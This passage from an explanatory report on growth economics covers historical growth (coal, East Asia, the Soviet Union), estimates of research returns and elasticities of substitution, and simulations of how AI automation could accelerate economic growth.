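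Sweden also shows that the energy didn't have to come from coal at first. Kander and Stern, in *Economic Growth and the Transition from Traditional to Modern Energy in Sweden*, attribute more than a third of growth between 1850 and 1950 to energy and better ways of using it. Until 1890, better use of traditional sources such as firewood contributed more than better use of modern ones.

### The case against coal

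Gregory Clark and David Jacks tried to estimate how much Britain would have grown without coal. According to Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal*, they used coal rents, coal prices and the price of firewood to work out how much more the alternatives would have cost. They concluded that Britain's coal deposits contributed a negligible amount to growth, though the Observatory calls the evidence admittedly speculative.

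The logic is that an input is worth only what it saves compared with the next best option. If fuel takes 5% of an economy's spending and the replacement costs twice as much, people lose at most about 5% of output. This is sound for a small change, but Wrigley's point about land is that replacing all of Britain's coal with firewood would have been a large change, which would have made firewood far more expensive. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much fuel Britain could have imported, and at what price.

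The economic historians Joel Mokyr and Deirdre McCloskey think ideas mattered more than fuel in the Industrial Revolution. Mokyr argues that it didn't strictly need steam power, since many early mills ran on water, and he mainly credits a culture in which scientists and craftsmen shared useful knowledge. McCloskey mainly credits a new respect for merchants and inventors, and notes that places without coal could buy it. These arguments are stronger for the first decades of industrialisation than for the later nineteenth century, when Britain used far more energy than its rivers and forests could have supplied.

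*Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2021) provides the most systematic test of coal's role. It compares the sizes of 2,180 European cities between 1300 and 1900 by distance from the nearest coalfield. Distance from coal made no difference to growth before 1750, but after that, cities closer to coal grew substantially faster.

Growing cities might have prompted people to look for coal nearby, in which case growth would have led to the discovery of coalfields rather than the reverse. Fernihough and O'Rourke therefore also use distance from rocks of the Carboniferous period, when much of Europe's coal formed, because cities could not have influenced the location of rocks over 300 million years old. They estimate that coal explains about 60% of the growth in Europe's city populations between 1750 and 1900.

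That is a large effect, but it concerns where people lived rather than how much Europe produced. If a manufacturer built a mill beside a coalfield instead of 200 kilometres away, one city would grow at the other's expense and total output might hardly change. The study is strong evidence that coal shaped the location of industry but weaker evidence about how much industry there would have been without coal, so it doesn't rule out Clark and Jacks's conclusion.

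### Coal without industrialisation

Coal alone was not sufficient for rapid growth. The cities in Fernihough and O'Rourke's study had coal nearby for 450 years before it affected their growth, because people had few uses for it beyond heating. According to Wrigley, England got about half its energy from coal by 1700, but rapid industrial growth came several decades later.

In China, a large supply of coal and a large population were not sufficient, even together, to accelerate growth. Ironworkers in northern China burned coal in the eleventh century, and in 1800 the country still had large deposits, along with about a third of the world's people. Kenneth Pomeranz, a historian of China, argues that the coal was too far from the rich workshops of the Yangtze delta to be much use there. The missing input was cheap transport on his view, high wages on Allen's and scientific knowledge on Mokyr's.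 We can't tell from this case which of them is right.

The Industrial Revolution was also much slower than explosive growth would be. By Kremer's figures, growth in income per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century. Even if coal was necessary for that acceleration, there is no historical example of energy supply keeping pace with world output growing at 30% a year. Whether it could depends on how fast power stations and solar panels can be built.

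### Capital in East Asia and China

The fastest sustained growth on record was in countries that invested heavily while catching up with richer ones. South Korea's economy grew almost 15% in 1973, and China's grew 14% in 2007. In *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1995), Alwyn Young used growth accounting, which divides growth between capital, labour and TFP, to find the sources of this growth in four economies between 1966 and about 1990. His figures for South Korea and Taiwan leave out farming.

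| Economy | Output growth per year | From capital | From labour | From TFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 7.3% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Singapore | 8.7% | 5.6 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| South Korea | 10.3% | 4.1 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Taiwan | 9.4% | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

Capital and labour account for at least two-thirds of growth in all four economies and nearly all of it in Singapore. Singapore raised investment from 11% of output to more than 40%, and the share of its population in work from 27% to 51%. As Paul Krugman pointed out in a 1994 essay, it couldn't repeat either increase, so much of its rapid growth was a one-time rise in the level of output, though one that lasted a generation.

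Chang-Tai Hsieh later questioned the result for Singapore. If capital had accumulated with so little technical progress, the return on it should have fallen sharply, but he found that it hadn't. His estimate of Singapore's TFP growth is about two percentage points higher than Young's. Even on his estimate, capital and labour would account for most of the growth.

China relied more on productivity. Barry Bosworth and Susan Collins estimate that its output grew 9.3% a year between 1978 and 2004, with TFP contributing 3.6 percentage points. Some of the TFP growth came from moving workers off farms and into factories, which a country can do only once. At its peak, investment exceeded 40% of output, about as much as some models of explosive growth require. A large economy can therefore sustain such investment for years, but with human workers that investment produced growth of 10% a year rather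 than 30%.

### The Soviet slowdown

*The Soviet Economic Decline*, a study by William Easterly and Stanley Fischer, provides figures for the Soviet Union, where investment stayed high and labour didn't keep up.

| Period | Growth in capital per worker, per year | Growth in output per worker, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| 1960s | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| 1970s | 5.0% | 2.1% |
| 1980–87 | 4.0% | 1.4% |

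Martin Weitzman had offered an explanation in 1970. He estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between capital and labour in Soviet industry at about 0.4, so extra machines soon became nearly useless without extra workers to run them. Over the whole period in the table, capital per worker rose almost eightfold. If capital starts with 40% of income and technology is constant, that increase raises output per worker 2.3-fold with σ at 1, but by only 38% with σ at 0.4. With σ at 0.4, no amount of capital could raise output per worker more than 41% above its starting level.

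Easterly and Fischer's estimates support Weitzman. If σ is low, Soviet TFP growth was roughly constant and diminishing returns to capital account for the slowdown. If σ is 1, the same figures imply that TFP growth fell from 2.8% a year in the 1950s to slightly below zero in the 1980s. Output figures alone can't easily distinguish the two explanations, and central planning could have caused either.

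Japan and South Korea also increased capital much faster than output, but their growth slowed less. Easterly and Fischer suggest that market economies may be better at substituting capital for labour, perhaps because their firms have more reason to design machines that need fewer workers. If so, σ depends partly on how an economy is organised, and the Soviet value may not apply elsewhere.

The Soviet case is strong evidence that capital is not a sufficient input while people operate the machines, but much weaker evidence about machines that can do the operators' jobs. In Weitzman's account, Soviet growth slowed because there were too few workers for the machines, and full automation would remove that shortage.

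### What catch-up growth leaves out

East Asia and the Soviet Union relied heavily on technology from richer countries. Their growth shows how quickly people can build factories and train workers when the designs already exist, but not how quickly a leading economy could discover new designs.

Small countries have exceeded 30% annual growth with outside help. Guyana's economy grew more than 60% in 2022, after foreign companies started pumping oil from large offshore fields. The capital, engineers and customers mostly came from abroad. Growth of 30% is therefore physically possible for a national economy, but the world as a whole couldn't achieve it the same way, because it has no outside source of capital, engineers or customers.

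### What past accelerations can establish

An input that was present in every acceleration may be necessary. World population and total energy capture both grew during the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so both are candidates. But there have been only two accelerations on a world scale, and they had many other things in common, including fertile land and a stable climate. An input may also have been necessary only with the technology of its time, as horses once were for moving goods overland.

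Historical evidence is better suited to showing that an input is not sufficient, because one clear counterexample is enough. Coal was not sufficient in Europe before 1750, and neither was capital in the Soviet Union. Each result holds only under the conditions of its case, and in every past economy a new worker took 15 or 20 years to raise. Countries have obtained labour faster through immigration, or by bringing more women into paid work, but those people already existed. Machines have replaced muscle and some routine calculation, but they have still needed people to run them. No past economy could manufacture workers, so we can't infer from the historical record how fast an economy that could do so would grow.

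## Statistical estimates of research returns and substitution

The growth models described earlier can represent an economy that manufactures workers, but their results depend on parameters that economists have to estimate using data from economies without that ability. Returns to research (r) largely determine whether automated research speeds itself up. The elasticity of substitution (σ) determines how much a scarce input limits what the other inputs can produce.

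### Returns to research in the whole economy

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) does this for the United States. Between 1948 and 2014, TFP grew 1.41% a year and research effort grew 5.15%, which gives an r of about 0.27. The data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020), whose slightly different method produced the familiar value of 0.32.

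Nobody has counted all the people whose ideas raised US productivity, so Bloom and his co-authors estimated the number of researchers from spending. They divided national investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Erdil and colleagues point out that a college graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015. It is also unclear whether this spending covers the research that raises TFP.

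TFP growth is also hard to measure, because it is whatever growth remains after economists account for everything else. Bosworth and Collins put China's TFP growth at 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004. Another widely used dataset gives a figure near zero for the same period, because it assumes China was already producing more in 1978. An estimate of r from the second dataset would also be near zero.

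Erdil and colleagues then fitted the idea equation to the US data, allowing for random shocks. They estimate r at 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06, assuming that research effort speeds up progress at all. The data only weakly support that assumption. If effort had no effect, an apparent effect this strong would still occur about 13% of the time. Technology and effort both rose so steadily (their correlation is 0.974) that 67 years of data provide about as much information on the equation's separate exponents as three independent years would.

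There are good reasons outside these data to believe that research raises productivity, but an r of 0.32 depends on this particular measure of research, which there is much less reason to trust.

### Returns to research in chips

Bloom and his co-authors compared the number of transistors on a computer chip with the semiconductor industry's research effort. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts grew about 35% a year, while research effort grew about 7% a year, or 18-fold in total. Dividing the first growth rate by the second gives an r of about 5.

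This estimate is based on attributing all the progress to researchers, but chipmakers also built much larger and more expensive factories. If those factories and other inputs accounted for half the progress, r would be about 2.5. In the model of Davidson and colleagues, AI would then have to do about 20% of the tasks in every sector, rather than 13%, for growth to accelerate. Erdil and colleagues also cite a critique by Guzey and others, who found that the result for chips changes greatly under other reasonable definitions of research effort.

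### Returns to research in software

Chess provides unusually good data. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests a day, and used the program's ratings to work out how much less computation it needed each year to play equally well. Between 2013 and 2024, its efficiency grew 55% a year, while the number of daily tests grew 23% a year.

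Dividing these growth rates gives an r of 2.4, but the full statistical model gives only 0.83. The simple method works best when technology and effort have both grown steadily for a long time, but Stockfish was improving faster than growth in its testing could sustain. With r at 0.83, testing that grows 23% a year eventually supports efficiency growth of about 19% a year, not 55%. The estimated effect of effort is statistically significant for Stockfish, but it may be misleading because developers might run more tests when they have promising ideas.

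| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
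| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Frontier AI models | *Efficiency vs Capability* | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 |

The evidence for most of these rows is much thinner than for chess. Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each of the other four fields, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. They derived the rate for SAT solvers from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a remark in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of an automating economy, uses a value of 1.25 drawn from this work, with about a tenfold range of uncertainty in one of the exponents behind it.

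The estimates for language models come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, show that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months if the estimates were right, r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, AI did all AI research, and nothing else held research back.

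Much of the disagreement about frontier models comes from differing estimates of how fast their algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates ranging from a 1.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency for training small models, through 2.5-fold for the largest, to tenfold when every kind of improvement is included. If research effort triples each year, the first two imply values of r of 0.4 and 0.8, and the last gives the 2.1 mentioned earlier. They also note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, which again implies an r just above 0.8. Recent figures are especially uncertain because outsiders have had little reliable information since 2024 about how much computation companies use to train their models.

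In the simulations of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research accelerates, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. AI research accelerated in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

### Why past returns may mislead

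Research effort is hard to define even where data are plentiful. For chess, we could count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower group usually grows faster because it starts small, so counting only that group gives a lower estimate of r. Estimates of r can also be too low if later recruits are less productive than the pioneers, because real effort then grows more slowly than headcount.

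Software researchers have also had increasing computing power for experiments. The estimate of r = 1.07 for frontier models counts only staff, whose numbers have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues show that the growth rate of research effort should instead be calculated as the average of the growth rates of all its inputs, weighted by spending. The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. If staff account for a third of research spending and chips for the rest, effort has nearly tripled each year, and r falls to about 0.85. AI labour is another input. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so estimates that count only people will increasingly overstate r.

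Past returns may also include gains that researchers can't repeat. For example, researchers can remove duplicated text from training data only once, and if software already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, they can make it at most twice as fast. But a new method may make more easy improvements possible, as happened in 2020 when Stockfish's developers added a small neural network and its efficiency jumped.

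How quickly research would respond to a sudden, large increase in AI researchers depends on λ, the exponent on research effort in the idea equation, so even a perfect estimate of r wouldn't be enough to predict it. In the chess data λ is 0.39, so ten times as much effort would make progress only 2.5 times as fast at first. If λ were 1, progress would be ten times as fast, even with the same r. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues' range for λ is 0.3 to 6, which is too wide to be of much use.

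### Substitution between labour and capital

Economists usually estimate σ by measuring how much more capital per worker firms use when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. But technology changes at the same time, so firms may buy more machines because wages have risen or because the machines have improved. Economists can separate the two effects only by assuming something about how technology changed.

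Jones and Tonetti cite a 2025 estimate by Alwyn Young that puts the elasticity of substitution at about 0.4–0.5. Reviews of the wider literature report a broader range. Gechert and colleagues (2022) collected more than 3,000 estimates from 121 studies. These average 0.9, but the figure falls to 0.3 after correcting for publication bias and weaknesses in method. Knoblach and colleagues (2020) put the long-run value for the US economy between 0.45 and 0.87.

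Almost all of these values are below 1, but they have very different implications for explosive growth. In the earlier example, machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up 95% of costs, while inputs stay fixed. Output then rises 3.6-fold if σ is 0.3, 20-fold if σ is 0.5, and about 500 billion-fold if σ is 0.9. With σ at 0.9, the bottleneck would not matter in practice.

These studies also don't measure the σ between tasks, which is the one the models use. Modellers commonly set it between 0.5 and 0.67, drawing on estimates of the σ between capital and labour. The two values can differ because, as noted earlier, firms also automate additional tasks when wages rise.

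There is a hint of this process in Young's data, which imply that capital has become less productive over time. This is surprising because computers have improved rapidly. Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern and explain it through automation. As machines take over more tasks, a given stock of machines has to cover more of them, which looks like declining productivity in a model without tasks.

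### Substitution between computing power and researchers

If AI companies could replace experiments with careful thought, a huge number of AI researchers could make rapid progress on a fixed stock of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far this is possible. They gathered 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, then compared research computing per employee with wages relative to the price of computing.

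The result depends entirely on what they count as an input:

- **Raw computing power.** The estimate of σ is 2.58, so computing and researchers are strong substitutes. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of spending.
- **Experiments as large as the newest models.** The estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and researchers perfect complements. The newest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment on that scale rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing became cheaper.

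The second version seems closer to the objection about computing power, since researchers worry that small experiments won't predict results in large models. But its data are particularly weak. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. The estimate quoted earlier, that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs, implies a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't bias σ, but a ratio that changed over the decade could.

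If σ is above 1, software progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips when r exceeds 1. If σ equals 1, part of the benefit of extra research labour is lost because computing doesn't grow with it, so r must be higher. It must exceed 3 if researchers' share of the combined input is one-third. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates only if it would do so with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

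A σ below 1 could still allow a large temporary speed-up. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a σ of 0.83 limits the gain from unlimited AI labour to about 30-fold. If computing and labour start with equal shares of cost, a σ of 0.5 would limit it to twofold. Companies have increased computing per researcher by orders of magnitude without the number of researchers becoming a hard limit, which is some evidence against very low values of σ for raw computing. This evidence is less persuasive if the scarce input is full-size experiments, because their cost has also risen.

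### Substitution between energy and other inputs

Estimates of σ for energy depend heavily on the period they cover. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021) studied the US economy since the Second World War and found that, from one year to the next, σ between energy and a combination of capital and labour is close to zero. A factory can't run its existing machines on much less electricity when the price rises. After oil prices jumped in the 1970s, however, energy-saving technology improved much faster, while technology that saves capital and labour improved more slowly. Over decades, firms can therefore replace far more energy than in a single year, but doing so takes research away from other improvements.

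Stern and Kander's estimate of σ for Sweden, described earlier, is below 1 even with two centuries of data, so using a longer period doesn't necessarily bring σ up to 1.

### From small changes to very large ones

Estimates from a few years of data probably understate how much substitution is possible over decades, because firms replace machines and redesign factories slowly, and inventors need time to respond to high prices. But an economy that grew 30% a year would be almost 14 times as large after ten years, so it might run into a shortage before firms and inventors could adjust. The lower short-run estimates may therefore be more relevant to a sudden acceleration. The higher long-run estimates also often include the effect of technology invented in response to scarcity, so a model that adds technical progress separately would count that technology twice.

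How much an input grows matters as much as the time available. Suppose an input that accounts for half of costs grows by 10%. Output rises 4.9% if σ is 1 and 4.8% if σ is 0.5, a difference hard to detect in economic data. If the same input grows a thousandfold, output rises 32-fold if σ is 1 but only twofold if σ is 0.5. Economists can learn more from prices than from output, but they still have to assume that σ stays the same far outside the observed range.

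The table lists the main estimates and a conclusion that depends on each.

| Parameter | Estimate | Data | What changes across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| r, whole economy | 0.25–0.32 | US TFP and research spending, 1948–2014 | If r is 0.1, fixed factors could receive only 10% of income, not 32%, before they stopped growth from accelerating |
| r, chips | About 5 | Transistor counts and industry research, 1971–2014 | If r is 1, AI must do all hardware research, not 20%, for that sector alone to reach the threshold |
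| r, AI software | About 0.4–3 | Efficiency of AI models, company staff and computing | Below 1, fully automated software research doesn't accelerate by itself |
| σ, capital and labour | 0.3–0.9 | Prices and quantities across firms, industries and countries | If the σ between tasks is similar, a few unautomated tasks are a severe limit at 0.3 and almost irrelevant at 0.9 |
| σ, computing and researchers | About 0 or 2.6 | Four AI companies, 2014–2024 | Near 0, software progress needs more chips; above 1, it can accelerate without them if r exceeds 1 |
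| σ, energy and other inputs | Near 0 within a year, higher over decades | US economy since the Second World War; Sweden over 200 years | Near 0, output can grow only as fast as energy supply and efficiency allow |

More years of the same data would do little to narrow most of these ranges, because the inputs tend to grow together. Ho and Whitfill argue for experiments instead. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

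## Simulations of an economy automated by AI

Economists have put estimates like these into models of the whole economy to simulate future growth. One simulation has growth of 2.5% a year in 2075, while another has 23% in 2027. The models share most of their theory, so comparing them can show which assumption explains the difference.

### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti first use their weak-link model to explain US history. They set σ between tasks at 0.3. When machines improve gradually, a firm hands a task to them at the moment when machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do:

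TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine productivity growth − labour productivity growth)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and anything else that raises productivity everywhere, such as higher quality.

Nobody can observe how fast people and machines improve at each task, so Jones and Tonetti infer these rates from the pace of automation. When machines take over tasks, the same workers concentrate on the remaining ones and get more of each done. If machines take over x% of the remaining human tasks each year, this concentration raises labour's measured productivity by x ÷ (1 − σ)%.

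In US private business between 1950 and 2023, labour's measured productivity grew 2.3% a year, and machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Concentration alone accounts for 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or 2.4 points, of that growth, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1%. TFP grew 1.2% a year and capital received 35% of income, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti suggest that a graduate without a computer would probably be only slightly better at inverting matrices or writing essays today than in 1950.

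The 3.6 points are a minimum if firms tend to automate the tasks that need the most labour. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard and bad at what people find easy.

Machines improved faster than people, which explains why 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950. The tasks they already did would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%, and machines' faster improvement would then have affected almost none of the economy's spending. The loss is smaller in farming (28%), where machines already did more of the work in 1950, and in the computer industry (20%), where the calculation doesn't stop automation until 1987.

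The simulations take their pace of automation from ChatGPT, which listed each industry's essential tasks and estimated how far firms had automated them at different dates. It estimated that machines did 33% of private-business tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The simulations' results depend heavily on these figures.

| Assumptions | Machines' lead over people, points a year | Share of TFP growth lost without new automation |
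|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 | close to zero |

A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen. In the last row, concentration explains only 1.2 points of labour's productivity growth. The other 1.1 points are assigned to the baseline, which then accounts for nearly all TFP growth without faster machines.

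ChatGPT could easily be wrong by that much. Its instructions also limited the lists to tasks that existed 75 years ago. This leaves out newer work, much of which people still do, so the lists may overstate how much of today's work machines do.

The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. In the January 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti, machines improved at least five points faster and essentially all TFP growth disappeared. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

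Separate evidence supports their case for a σ below 1. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of US business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%, as a σ below 1 implies.

### Two projections from the same history

For their projections, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A fixed share of output pays for research, and new ideas improve machines much more than people. Better machines take over more tasks in production and research, which raises output, and the higher output pays for more research. The returns to research are one third, close to the familiar 0.32, and people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year.

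In the first projection, AI continues past patterns, so machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than with constant growth.

In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless there are some tasks that machines can never do.

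Jones and Tonetti run each projection under three assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do every task, the share left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or people always have to do 3% of tasks. In the projection where AI continues past patterns, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years.

The simulated growth paths look alike at first because the assumptions differ only about the last few tasks. People still do 19% of tasks in the model today. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks every year, that share would take 108 years to shrink to 3%. Until then, growth depends on how fast machines take over the other tasks. Automation speeds up in the simulations, so the paths separate somewhat earlier. At 4.2% a year, the historical rate in the computer industry, the same reduction would take 43 years.

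So decades of growth data might not show whether some tasks can never be automated, even though long-run growth depends on it. Growth explodes with full automation, but if 3% of tasks are left to people, it eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve.

The middle case depends on a single number, Φ, which measures how strongly automation, ideas and output reinforce one another. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth eventually settles at

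population growth × Φ ÷ (1 − Φ)

When AI continues past patterns, Φ is 0.95 and, with the population growing 1% a year, long-run growth is 19% a year. If Φ were 0.90, growth would be 9%, and if Φ were 1, growth would have no limit. The data aren't precise enough to distinguish between these values. In the January draft, Φ was above 1, so growth eventually exploded, but income in 2060 was still only 19% above the constant-growth path, compared with 13% in the March version. The slow start is therefore a much more robust result than anything the model implies about the next century.

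When machines improve like computers, Φ is about 2, and growth still takes around 40 years to explode. Jones showed faster runs of this projection in May 2026, with growth of 7.3% in 2030 and 13% in 2040. He uses self-driving cars as an example of how long the last tasks can take to automate. They completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, more than 20 years ago.

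### Objections to the slow acceleration

Dominic Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) makes five criticisms of the January draft. Overall, Coey complains that a growth economist would have recognised all the model's parts ten years ago, so the model is unlikely to change the minds of people who expect fast growth from AI.

1. **Research has no direction.** New ideas improve machines at every task together. In reality, companies would have strong reasons to work on the tasks that hold output back.
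2. **AI can't improve itself separately.** The model has one stock of ideas, so progress in AI software can't run ahead of progress elsewhere.
3. **AI may change the parameters.** It could help scientists to combine earlier work (a higher φ in the idea equation) or to choose better projects (a higher λ).
4. **There are no digital workers.** AI labour could accumulate through its own investment and make up for the slow growth of human labour.
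5. **People and machines never work on a task together.** If AI made people better at the bottleneck tasks, those tasks would hold back growth less.

The first criticism is weaker than it seems because, as Clancy notes, this incentive isn't new, and the model uses the pace of automation that the incentive has produced so far. The fourth criticism holds only if digital workers can do tasks that other machines can't. Otherwise they wouldn't speed up growth in the model, because its machines can already replace people completely within any task they are able to do.

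The second and fifth could change the results considerably. Davidson and colleagues give software research its own feedback loop, and their simulation reaches a singularity in about six years. If people must always do 3% of tasks, but working with AI makes them 3% better at those tasks every year, long-run growth would be 3% instead of 0.5%.

Jones and Tonetti's March version appeared 18 days after Coey's post. It includes the projection in which all machines improve like computers, which shows what faster progress would do, but it still uses a single stock of ideas and treats people and machines as separate. Coey accepts that proposing extensions is much easier than building them.

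Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, because robots may match people at general physical work by about 2030. After that, σ between human and machine tasks would hardly matter, and any weak links would be inputs such as energy. This fits Jones and Tonetti's own full-automation case, so the disagreement is about when machines will be able to do the remaining tasks. The blog's forecast for robots relies partly on extending rapid progress in cognitive work to physical work, which is a large step.

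### Epoch AI's simulation

*GATE*, Epoch AI's model, starts from computing power instead of past automation. Investment buys chips and pays for research that improves hardware and software. The resulting computation trains more capable AI and runs more copies of it. Once training computation passes a threshold, each tenfold increase lets AI do the same additional share of tasks, until it can do all of them. AI workers then raise output, which funds more investment.

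The model has a single planner who knows how AI will develop and divides output between consumption and several kinds of investment to make people as well off as possible over time. Building too much capital at once is costly. Total factor productivity (TFP) is constant, so AI can't speed up growth through research that raises productivity in the wider economy, though research on chips and AI software does respond to investment.

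Epoch AI set the parameter that governs substitution between tasks at −0.65, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. This setting produced the earlier results of growth above 20% with 30% of tasks automated and above 30% with 50–70% automated.

Such growth is surprising when people still do most tasks. The speed of automation partly explains it. Suppose digital workers are plentiful, displaced people can move to other tasks, and AI's share of tasks rises from 30% to 40%. The total amount of work done then rises by 48%, and if labour has an exponent of 0.6, output rises by 26% even before anyone builds more ordinary capital. The economy grows 26% in a year if the change takes one year, but only 2.4% a year if it takes ten.

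Epoch AI added three frictions to see whether they would prevent the acceleration:

- Investors act as if research on chips and software were worth only a tenth as much as it is.
- They think there is a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers who lose their tasks to AI can't move to others.

With all three, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and becomes explosive at around full automation. Making tasks harder to substitute for one another usually doesn't prevent the acceleration either.

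Some of the results are implausible. In the default simulation, the world economy grows 23% in 2027, which Epoch AI itself calls far too aggressive. The optimal investment in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. For comparison, OpenAI and its partners planned to spend $500 billion on their Stargate data centres over several years.

The planner invests so much because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all their work, achieving this six months sooner might be worth roughly $25 trillion. Undervaluing research hardly changes the initial investment, but adding the investors' doubts reduces it to about 15% of world output, still far above anything companies have spent.

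Epoch AI can't identify the main reason for the difference. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on AI profits, or they may be unsure how much it will cost to automate physical work. *GATE* doesn't distinguish physical tasks from cognitive ones, so automation in the model doesn't require robots. It also assumes that firms use AI for a task as soon as AI can do it. But *GATE* also omits things that would make growth faster, such as rising TFP and the possibility of very rapid improvement in AI software on a fixed number of chips.

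Epoch AI treats the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. But a model so wrong about present investment is also a poor guide to the speed of automation, because investment determines that speed. The figure of 20% growth at 30% automation also depends on investment. With far less of it, AI would take longer to automate 30% of tasks, and growth at that point would be lower.

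### Short-run calculations and Anthropic's scenarios

Other economists have asked only how much AI might add over the next several years. Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), used a simple formula:

rise in TFP = share of the economy's tasks that AI takes over × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu expected AI to take over about 4.6% of tasks within ten years, with an average cost saving of about 14%. Multiplying these gives a total rise in TFP of about 0.7%, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), used larger values in the same formula and got about 0.7 percentage points a year. With Acemoglu's cost saving, AI would have to take over nearly half of all tasks to reach that figure.

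This tenfold disagreement is entirely about how much work AI will do and how much money it will save. The formula can't be used to determine whether explosive growth is possible, because it leaves out research and new capital and is accurate only for small changes. Even if AI did a third of the economy's work for free, the total gain under the formula would be only 33%, or 2.9% a year over a decade.

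Anthropic's model, by Korinek and colleagues, covers a similar period in more detail. It divides jobs into cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, and all others, such as construction. AI directly affects only the first group. Users choose how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms adopt it, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces workers instead of helping them, and how many new tasks it creates for people. Two more settings describe how easy it is for displaced workers to find other jobs.

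| Scenario | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme | 32% higher |

The modest scenario is only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. The substantial scenario is comparable to Aghion and Bunel's estimate and close to what the median respondent expected in a survey of US adults. Korinek and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the scenarios.

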